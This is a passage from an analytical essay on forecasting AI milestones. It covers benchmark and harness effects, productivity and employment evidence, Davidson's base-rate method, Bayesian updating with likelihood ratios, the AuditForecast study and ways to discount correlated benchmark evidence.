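METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month doubling rate. A forecaster could support almost any view of where the trend was going by picking the convenient number.

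METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That judgement is sensible, but it isn't new evidence that the trend is continuing, because it partly assumes the trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

### Two scores for one model

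ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long sessions, which is how OpenAI designed its models to work.

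OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public version of the games. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed these two settings, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it reasonably argues that customers don't use the model with its memory switched off.

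Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness, far above its best result in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a still remarkable improvement of 55 points rather than 92.

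Comparing models over time requires scores from the standard harness, because otherwise a better harness looks like a better model. Someone forecasting what a commercially available system can do should prefer scores from the setup customers get. In either case, the forecaster should choose which score to use before seeing the results and report that choice beside the score.

### Measured and self-reported speed-up

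Better AI test scores don't always make people faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% on software engineering benchmarks between 2023 and 2024. METR ran the trial mentioned earlier after that rise, in the first half of 2025, and found that developers were 19% slower with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed they were faster.

The design was strong because it randomly assigned which tasks a developer could do with AI. METR (2026) found this design harder to repeat in a larger study that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The AI Futures Project used these results in its forecasts as uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04.

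METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

Suppose that 100 tasks take an hour each without AI, and that AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 20%. If developers keep 30 of the 40 tasks that benefit out of the study, the study would measure a saving of only 5 hours across 70 tasks, or about 7%.

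METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell by how much. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain. He is right, but continuing to quote the 19% slowdown as if it described the tools of 2026 would be just as wrong. The developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence of its value to them, but only weak evidence that it makes them faster, because the earlier group also liked the tools and was wrong about how they affected its speed.

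Inside an AI company, self-reports can differ even more from measurements. METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The measured rate of improvement in Anthropic's models was 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

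Both figures could in principle be right. Suppose, again with invented shares, that half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half on experiments that run no faster. The total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54, a speed-up of only 1.85. Using 12 as the speed-up in overall AI progress would therefore be a large overestimate, even if every employee had answered accurately.

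The measured figure is uncertain too. It rests on an index of many benchmarks, most of which have answers that are easy to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

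### Hiring and jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed current data on jobs, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would be at 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 21/110, or 19%. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

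Total employment in the sample grew about 6% over the same period, and about 4% in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar findings by other researchers in the United States and Britain.

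The study describes a pattern and does not claim to prove its cause. Several rival explanations exist:

- *Interest rates.* Higher rates could have hit the exposed industries harder. But the gap survives an adjustment for this, and it went on widening long after rates had peaked.
- *A slump in technology.* The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.
- *The pandemic.* Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT. By November 2022, however, exposed jobs had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall isn't just a correction.
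- *Education.* The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education level of each occupation. This may point to another cause, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books.
- *The sample.* The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample contains more large firms than the economy as a whole, and about 30% of its job titles were missing before the researchers filled in what they could.

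*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, adds that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring. I think AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, mainly because interest rates alone wouldn't produce the combination of age and automating use. No one knows how large that part is.

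Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be a poor guide to the software milestone, because employers would have used the tools of the past three years in the same way whether or not 40-hour tasks were within reach by 2028. The gap deserves more weight in a forecast about the automation of office work. Even there, an employer may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, and to that extent the payroll figures measure employers' opinions about AI. Forecasters can follow the trend in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab plans to update monthly.

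Job postings appear sooner than payroll data and are easier to collect, but they record employers' intentions to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more vacancies with less intent to fill them. So postings could rise while hiring falls, and a forecaster who only counted postings would get the direction of hiring wrong.

Hiring at the AI laboratories looks more relevant, since a company close to automating its own programming might need fewer programmers. But it might instead want more, if each one can now direct many AI systems. Without knowing which effect is larger, a forecaster cannot tell whether a rise in vacancies has a likelihood ratio above or below 1. A change in the mix of roles would be easier to interpret, for example if a laboratory almost stopped hiring junior engineers while still releasing models at the same rate. However,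 outsiders mostly see job advertisements, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the company's staffing data.

### Newman's indicators, nearly two years later

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Steve Newman (2025) chose his indicators by describing two futures and looking for differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace humans cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI becomes excellent at neat problems with clear answers but struggles with the rest, and by 2035 it has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone did. In his fast scenario, researchers overcome these limits through several breakthroughs. Even in the fast scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

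This is a good way to find indicators with a high likelihood ratio, because it excludes anything that would happen in both scenarios. He expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025, and on nearly all of them in 2026, if the fast scenario was right. Enough time has passed to check several of them.

Progress beyond problems with clear answers was central to the difference between the scenarios, and the evidence so far favours the slow one. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers work that calls for judgement as well as coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The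 models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check.

*Use of AI agents for long tasks.* Programmers have clearly adopted agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In its February update, METR said that one such agent had written about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for shared software. People agree less about how long a task agents can complete. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The comparison deserves weight because it uses actual work. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give better models messier tasks, the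 success rate will understate the improvement.

One indicator is very high scores on the hardest tests. Newman mentioned superhuman results on Humanity's Last Exam as a possible 2025 sign of the fast scenario. The best score was still about 37% in early 2026, so this sign was late, if it appeared at all. The ARC-AGI-3 results followed in September, on a test that did not exist when he wrote.

Rising investment is only weak evidence for the fast scenario over the slow one. Spending on data centres has continued to grow, as the fast scenario requires, but this growth also fits the slow scenario, which gives no date for its possible pullback.

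Some of the other indicators are too vague to check. Newman wanted to see whether OpenAI's next reasoning model "consistently wows people", and two forecasters might never agree on whether it did. He also pointed out that slow adoption need not mean slow progress toward AGI if regulation and habit are holding back adoption but not AI development itself.

Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that anyone outside the laboratories would be able to see it. METR's study of Anthropic has made it partly visible. Its headline finding was that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. Newman's *slow* scenario also has AI accelerating the work of researchers, "by only a factor of two", so the finding is weaker evidence of fast progress than many readers took it to be. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because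 he was describing people's work and METR measured the improvement of models. Still, a doubling is roughly what he expected even if AGI was more than ten years away, so a forecaster using his scenarios should give the finding a likelihood ratio not much above 1. A fivefold speedup on METR's measure would be much harder to fit into the slow scenario.

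## Setting a base rate and updating it with evidence

A forecaster who updates odds needs a starting probability, and she can't look one up for an event that has never happened. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) suggests a way to get one from very little information. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Every year this person learns how much research and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

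### Counting the failed years

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each year. The mathematician Laplace had studied the same problem with sunrises. He calculated that if all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, the probability that it will rise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This amounts to adding two imaginary observations to the real ones, one sunrise and one failure to rise.

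Applied to AGI after 64 failed years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the next 16. Davidson thinks this is far too high. Before the first trial, the rule relies only on its two imaginary observations, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and using monthly trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

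His solution is to keep one imaginary success and add many more imaginary failures. Call the number of these "virtual failures" b. Before any real trial, one observation out of b + 1 is a success, so the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1), and b is 1/(first-trial probability) − 1. After n real failures there are b + n + 1 observations, still with one success among them:

chance that the next trial fails = (b + n)/(b + n + 1)

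If it does fail, n goes up by one, and the chance that the following trial also fails is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2). To get the chance of m more failures in a row, multiply the m fractions. Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves:

chance of m more failures after n = (b + n)/(b + n + m)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300 per year, so b is 299. By the start of 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI. The chance that the next three years also pass without it is 369/372, or 99.2%, which leaves a 0.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2028.

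The formula assumes one virtual success. Using more would express greater confidence about how hard AGI is, so failures would change the forecast less. Suppose someone starts with a 1/100 chance per year and then sees 100 years of failure. The annual chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with 0.1. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and prefers a value between 0.5 and 1. A value of 1 also makes the first-trial probability easier to interpret, because 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years.

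### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability has more influence on the result than any other input, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases:

- *Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build.* He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes is biased, so he marks this down to a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300.
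- *Other transformative technologies now in development.* If each had a first-trial probability above 1/100, the method would predict more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable.
- *Technologies that have transformed work and society.* Assuming that history contains two of them, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
- *Famous mathematical conjectures.* Mathematicians solve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 per year. These data are the best of the four, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

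He considers all these arguments weak and accepts any value from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The table shows how the choice changes the forecast. The last column applies his formula to the later dates.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2020 | AGI by the end of 2028, as seen at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 4.1% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 0.8% |
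| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(Epoch AI's explanation of the report puts the preferred first-trial probability at 4%. That is a slip, and 4% is roughly the resulting forecast for 2036.)

In this model, seventy years of failure to build AGI greatly lower the estimated chance of success only for someone who began as an optimist. The failures cut an annual chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but they cut 1/300 only to 1/370. People sometimes argue from these failures that AGI can't be close, but anyone who arrives at 0.3% for 2028 does so mainly because they assumed from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

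The same is true of the suspicion that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that it is impossible, and otherwise uses 1/300. Sixty-four failures were certain if AGI is impossible and 82% probable if it isn't (299/363), so the 20% rises only to 23%. Including this possibility lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

### Years, researchers or computing power

AGI is surely less likely to arrive in a year when ten people work on AI than in a year when a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the AI research done so far, measured in researcher-years. He uses percentages because he expects each 1% increase to produce the same amount of progress. A field that grows at a steady rate then completes the same number of trials every year.

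He chooses the new first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. But AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 failed years count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the figure from counting calendar years.

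If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, his central figure rises to 15%. Computing gets cheaper every year and companies were spending more on it, so this definition produces many trials before 2036. This version is now the most outdated because his final calculation assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2036. By the RAND review's figures, some runs may already have cost that much in early 2026. A forecaster using this version today needs new assumptions about spending.

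Davidson's central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 is a weighted average over all three definitions, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. More sceptical inputs give 1%, and more optimistic ones 18%. He also calculated that the 8% falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025. The 8% includes the chance of AGI arriving in five years that have now passed, so 4.6% is closer to what his central inputs imply today, although the spending inputs are outdated.

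### What the base rate leaves out

The person in isolation has never seen an AI system. Davidson excludes test results, extrapolations of progress, estimates of the computing power that AGI needs, comparisons with the brain, and surveys of AI researchers, so most of the indicators in the previous section can still be used as evidence. In an appendix, he suggests which way some of the omitted evidence should move the forecast. The gap between the systems of 2021 and AGI was a reason to lower it for the next few years, though this reason has weakened as the systems have improved. Surveys and a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra based on computing power were reasons to raise it. He thought economic history could move it either way, because American growth has been very steady for 150 years but world growth has sped up over the very long run.

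One reader, commenting on Epoch AI's explanation, called the whole approach useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability. AI research has indeed not been a series of separate attempts to build AGI. Davidson replies to this kind of criticism that the model doesn't need trials. It can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and he argues that another reasonable distribution would change the result by less than a factor of two. This defends the calculation, but it doesn't make the distribution any easier to choose, and the reader is right that the historical cases provide little evidence about it.

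AGI may need several separate breakthroughs. Davidson tested this possibility by requiring two independent achievements, and then a hundred, while keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because success became less likely in the early years and more likely later. But these versions assume we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If three were missing and each had a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This calculation assumes the three are independent, so the result is too low if one breakthrough would make the others easier.

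The method is also poor at telling similar milestones apart. The historical cases would look much the same for AGI as for a slightly easier goal, so the first-trial probability would hardly change. For goals with a measurable rate of progress, Davidson recommends extrapolating that progress instead. METR's time horizons measure progress towards the software milestone defined earlier, so 0.8% would be a bad starting point for it.

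### Multiplying several likelihood ratios

The next step is to bring in the evidence that the base rate ignored. Bayes' rule works for a whole set of indicators just as it does for one. With two indicators, E1 and E2, and M for "the milestone comes in time":

odds after both = odds before × P(E1 and E2 | M) / P(E1 and E2 | not M)

The probability of seeing both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second once the first has appeared. Splitting the top and bottom of the fraction in this way gives:

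odds after both = odds before × [P(E1 | M) / P(E1 | not M)] × [P(E2 | M and E1) / P(E2 | not M and E1)]

This is exact and needs no assumption about how the indicators are related, but the last bracket is awkward to fill in. The forecaster has to judge how probable high test scores are, given that spending is already high, both if the milestone will come and if it won't. Most people judge each indicator separately.

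The step that needs conditional independence is the replacement of P(E2 | M and E1) by P(E2 | M), and of P(E2 | not M and E1) by P(E2 | not M). It has to hold in both kinds of world. Only then does the last bracket become the ordinary likelihood ratio of E2. Repeating the step for further indicators gives the familiar rule for k of them:

odds after all = odds before × LR1 × LR2 × … × LRk

If five hypothetical indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are conditionally independent, together they multiply the odds by 32.

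| Indicators counted | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 7% |
| 4 | 80% | 14% |
| 5 | 89% | 24% |

Two forecasters who agree about the evidence can therefore end up at 89% and 24%, because their odds differed by a factor of 25 at the start and still do at the end. With the same evidence, someone who starts from the 0.8% calculated above gets to 21%. Reaching 50% would take a combined ratio of 123, or about seven such indicators. This is why it helps to ask a forecaster for her base rate before arguing about her evidence.

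Because all five indicators point the same way, she should also be suspicious of how she chose them. If she had overlooked three others with a ratio of ½ each, adding them would lower the 89% to 50%. And the 89% is too high if some of the five overlap, which the next section corrects for.

Overlap between the evidence and the base rate is just as damaging. A forecaster who defines trials by computing power has already counted the growth of computing power. If she then multiplies by a likelihood ratio for record spending on data centres, she counts most of that growth again.

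### AuditForecast

Few people have tested whether following these steps explicitly improves forecasts. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models instead of human forecasters. Its system, AuditForecast, is a set of instructions for an AI agent that can search the web and run calculations. Such agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability, and nobody can tell how the number follows from the discussion. AuditForecast makes the agent show, in three stages, how it reaches its probability.

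The agent first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question. It then commits to that model, searches only for the data needed to run it, and calculates a base probability.

The agent then looks for developments that might change this number, which Cao and colleagues call factors. Each factor has to pass two checks, one for each kind of overlap described above. It fails the scope check if the base model already takes it into account. It fails the independence check if it has the same underlying cause as another factor, in which case the agent merges the two or drops one.

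Finally, the agent gives each remaining factor a likelihood ratio and multiplies the base odds by all of them.

In one example, the agent had to estimate the probability that Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The price overnight was $296.71, and the shares typically moved about 1.5% a day. A standard model of share prices gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied these odds by 0.85 for weak stock index futures, by 0.78 for several recent failures to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for good earnings and a large share buyback. The final odds were 0.229, a probability of 19%. The shares did not close above $300. Three "deep research" agents, which search more widely and write long reports, had given 75%, 45% and 43%.

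The example also shows how hard the scope check is. The agent argued that weak futures lay outside the model because the model assumes no trend in the price. But it took the overnight price about an hour after the futures figures, and by then Apple had already slipped from its last close of $297.84. So at least part of the bad news was probably already in the base probability. The same goes for the earnings, which were almost three weeks old. In this case the two errors nearly cancelled out.

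Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from FutureX, a set of forecasting questions for AI agents. Two of the models answered 831 questions and the third answered 709. All the questions were still open when the agents answered, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. The comparison agent used the same language model and could also search the web, but it reasoned in prose. The table gives the Brier scores.

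| Language model | Questions | Prose agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.127 | – | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.122 | – | 0.121 |
| Gemini-3-flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
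| Gemini-3-flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| Gemini-3-flash | FutureX | 0.167 | – | 0.132 |

AuditForecast beat the prose agent in all nine comparisons and the market price in four out of six. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions, but only from 0.254 to 0.252 on its sports questions, which is still slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

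Much of the benefit seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price or other value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the factors improved this only to 0.094. Two specialised time-series forecasting programs scored 0.124. When Cao and colleagues had the agent list and weight its evidence without requiring a base probability, it almost always started from an arbitrary 50% and added or subtracted points. This version did worse than AuditForecast on both markets with both GPT models, for example scoring 0.124 against 0.115 on Polymarket with GPT-5.4.

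### Taking the method apart

To find out which steps matter, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Complete AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Base probability only, no factors | 0.0802 |
| Factors add or subtract percentage points | 0.0807 |
| Agent weighs the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
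| No independence check | 0.0824 |

The complete version did best on these events. Surprisingly, the base probability alone did better than every version that used the factors but left out one of the steps.

The differences are very small, though, and the order of the bottom four rows could easily be chance. Leaving out the independence check raised the average by 0.006, or 0.22 in total over the 37 events. A single event could account for that, if it happened after the complete version had given it 63% and the version without the check had given it 40%.

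The evidence on what the independence check does is better. Cao and colleagues separately analyzed the 43% of events where the agent had merged related factors. On these events, the agent used an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. The average change in log odds was 0.15 with the check, enough to move an even chance to 54%, and 0.24 without it, enough to move it to 56%. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.088 with the check and 0.104 without it. Two other language models then searched the forecasts for factors with a common cause. The check reduced double counting from 12.7% to 5.8% by one model's count and to 8.7% by the other's. So the check helps, but an agent that checks its own factors still misses some of the overlap.

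The agent writes down every ratio, so researchers can grade them afterwards. For a set of stock questions, Cao and colleagues had a language model research what had happened to the shares and compare its findings with the agent's factors. The model rated 73% of the factors as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. The agent overstated factors considerably more often than it understated them. It also missed some important ones. Only about half of its stock forecasts for 22 April included the Iran ceasefire as a factor, although that news drove much of the day's rally and often appeared in the agent's search notes.

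These grades are rough, because the judge knew how each question had turned out. A ratio of 0.85 indicates weak evidence, which should often point the wrong way even when the forecaster has assessed it correctly. But a tendency to overstate the evidence would matter a great deal in a forecast with many factors, because the errors multiply. If the correct ratio for each of the five indicators in the invented example were 1.5 instead of 2, the forecast would rise from 20% to 65%, not 89%.

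### From share prices to AI milestones

Every question in the main tests resolved within a week of the forecast, so the scores can't show whether the method works for an AI milestone several years away. Even for short-range questions, the evidence is weaker than 831 independent results would be, because many shares rise and fall together on the same day.

The base probability is the hardest part of the method to transfer from share prices to the software milestone. For a share price, the agent can look up the current value and estimate the usual daily movement from a long record. A similar model for the milestone would extrapolate METR's 80% time horizon, which for Claude Opus 4.6 was just over five doublings short of 40 hours. Suppose the forecaster expects seven doublings between early 2026 and the end of 2028, or one about every five months, with an invented standard deviation of two doublings.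 Her model gives an 83% chance of reaching 40 hours. If she expects five doublings, or one every seven months, the chance is 48%. Both rates are defensible, and she has no long record for estimating the standard deviation. She would also have to lower whichever probability she chose to account for the milestone's other conditions, such as the secret tasks.

The updates also differ in size. In the events with merged factors, AuditForecast changed the log odds by an average of 0.15. Five indicators, each with a ratio of 2, together change them by 3.5, more than twenty times as much. Cao and colleagues tested small corrections to a good model, whereas AI forecasters often start with a poor model and rely mostly on the evidence, so double counting and overstated ratios distort their forecasts far more.

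The two checks are still easy to borrow, and they can change which evidence a forecaster uses. If she sets her base probability by extrapolating METR's time horizons, a new model that lands on the trend line is not a reason to adjust it, even if the model is widely covered in the news. A law that restricts the sale of the most capable systems would be a reason, because the trend doesn't account for it.

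## Finding and removing double counting

In the last section's invented example, five indicators with a likelihood ratio of 2 each raised a forecast from 20% to 89%. The 89% is correct only if each indicator adds information that the other four lack. If all five reflect the same fact, the forecaster has counted it five times, and the correct answer is 33%, the same as for one indicator. Real evidence usually lies between these extremes, so the forecaster has to work out how much the indicators overlap and how much to discount them.

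### One ability, many benchmarks

A new model often sets records in mathematics, coding and science on the day of its release. One general improvement may have produced all three records, in which case treating them as three separate reasons to expect the milestone sooner would count the same evidence more than once. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the idea that every benchmark measures a distinct, unrelated ability "the naive assumption of many leaderboards".

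Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how closely benchmark scores move together. They applied principal component analysis to the results of 77 language models on eight benchmarks. This method first finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. That sum, called the first component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the scores. It was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. Two further components, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

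Later studies of newer models found much the same. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under the same conditions. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) borrows its approach from research on human intelligence, where one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

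| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

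The shares depend on which models and tests a study includes. Krakauer also divided his models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The last group contains four models, too few to establish that AI abilities are becoming less correlated.

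### Correlation across models and correlation given the outcome

These studies show that a model that scores high on one benchmark tends to score high on others. Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Putting these numbers straight into a forecast would be a mistake.

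Part of the correlation comes from time. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and as Epoch AI points out, models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Zhu removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict and analysed what was left. The main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu took the idea from a study by Kearns, who adjusted for model scale instead of release date and found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

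Even the adjusted figures compare many models in one world, so they do not measure conditional independence, which is about how scores vary across possible worlds. To assess it, the forecaster has to imagine all the worlds in which the milestone comes in time and ask whether, at the same date, those with an unusually high score on one test also tend to have an unusually high score on the other. She then has to do the same for the worlds in which it does not come in time.

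Correlation across models can be higher or lower than correlation across worlds. If two tests improve every year in every world, their scores will be almost perfectly correlated across ten years of models, even if a surprise on one test in 2027 doesn't help predict the other. Now suppose that five companies release models in the same month, and each company is strong on a different test. The correlation across those five models may be close to zero. But if a new training method either works that year and raises all the scores, or fails and raises none, the tests are strongly correlated across worlds.

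No dataset contains the correlation the forecaster needs, so she has to estimate it. One way is to assume the milestone will come in time, then imagine that the first test result is one standard deviation above what she would expect in that case. If she would then expect the second result to be 0.8 standard deviations above its own average, her correlation is 0.8. The studies can inform this estimate, and the figures adjusted for release date are the better guide.

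### How much to discount correlated evidence

There is a simple correction for indicators that are equally strong and equally correlated. Suppose each indicator follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 in worlds where the milestone does not come and d in worlds where it does. The log likelihood ratio of a reading x is then:

d × (x − d/2)

For n indicators with an average reading of m, these add up to n × d × (m − d/2). That total is correct if the indicators are conditionally independent.

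Now suppose that every pair has the same correlation r in both kinds of world. The differences between the indicators are useless as evidence, because they have the same distribution whether or not the milestone comes. All the information is in the average m, whose log likelihood ratio is d × (m − d/2) divided by the variance of m. To find that variance, take the variance of the sum, which consists of n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r, and divide by n²:

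variance of m = [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Without correlation, the variance would be 1/n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r and so divides the evidence by the same amount:

correct log likelihood ratio = (sum of the separate log likelihood ratios) / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In the invented example, each ratio of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, and the five add up to 3.47. If r is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. Dividing 3.47 by 4.2 gives 0.83, which is the logarithm of a combined ratio of 2.3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.57, and the probability from 20% to 36%. The table shows the result for other correlations.

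| Correlation r | Divisor | Combined ratio | Forecast | Equivalent number of independent indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 63% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 44% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 36% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 33% | 1 |

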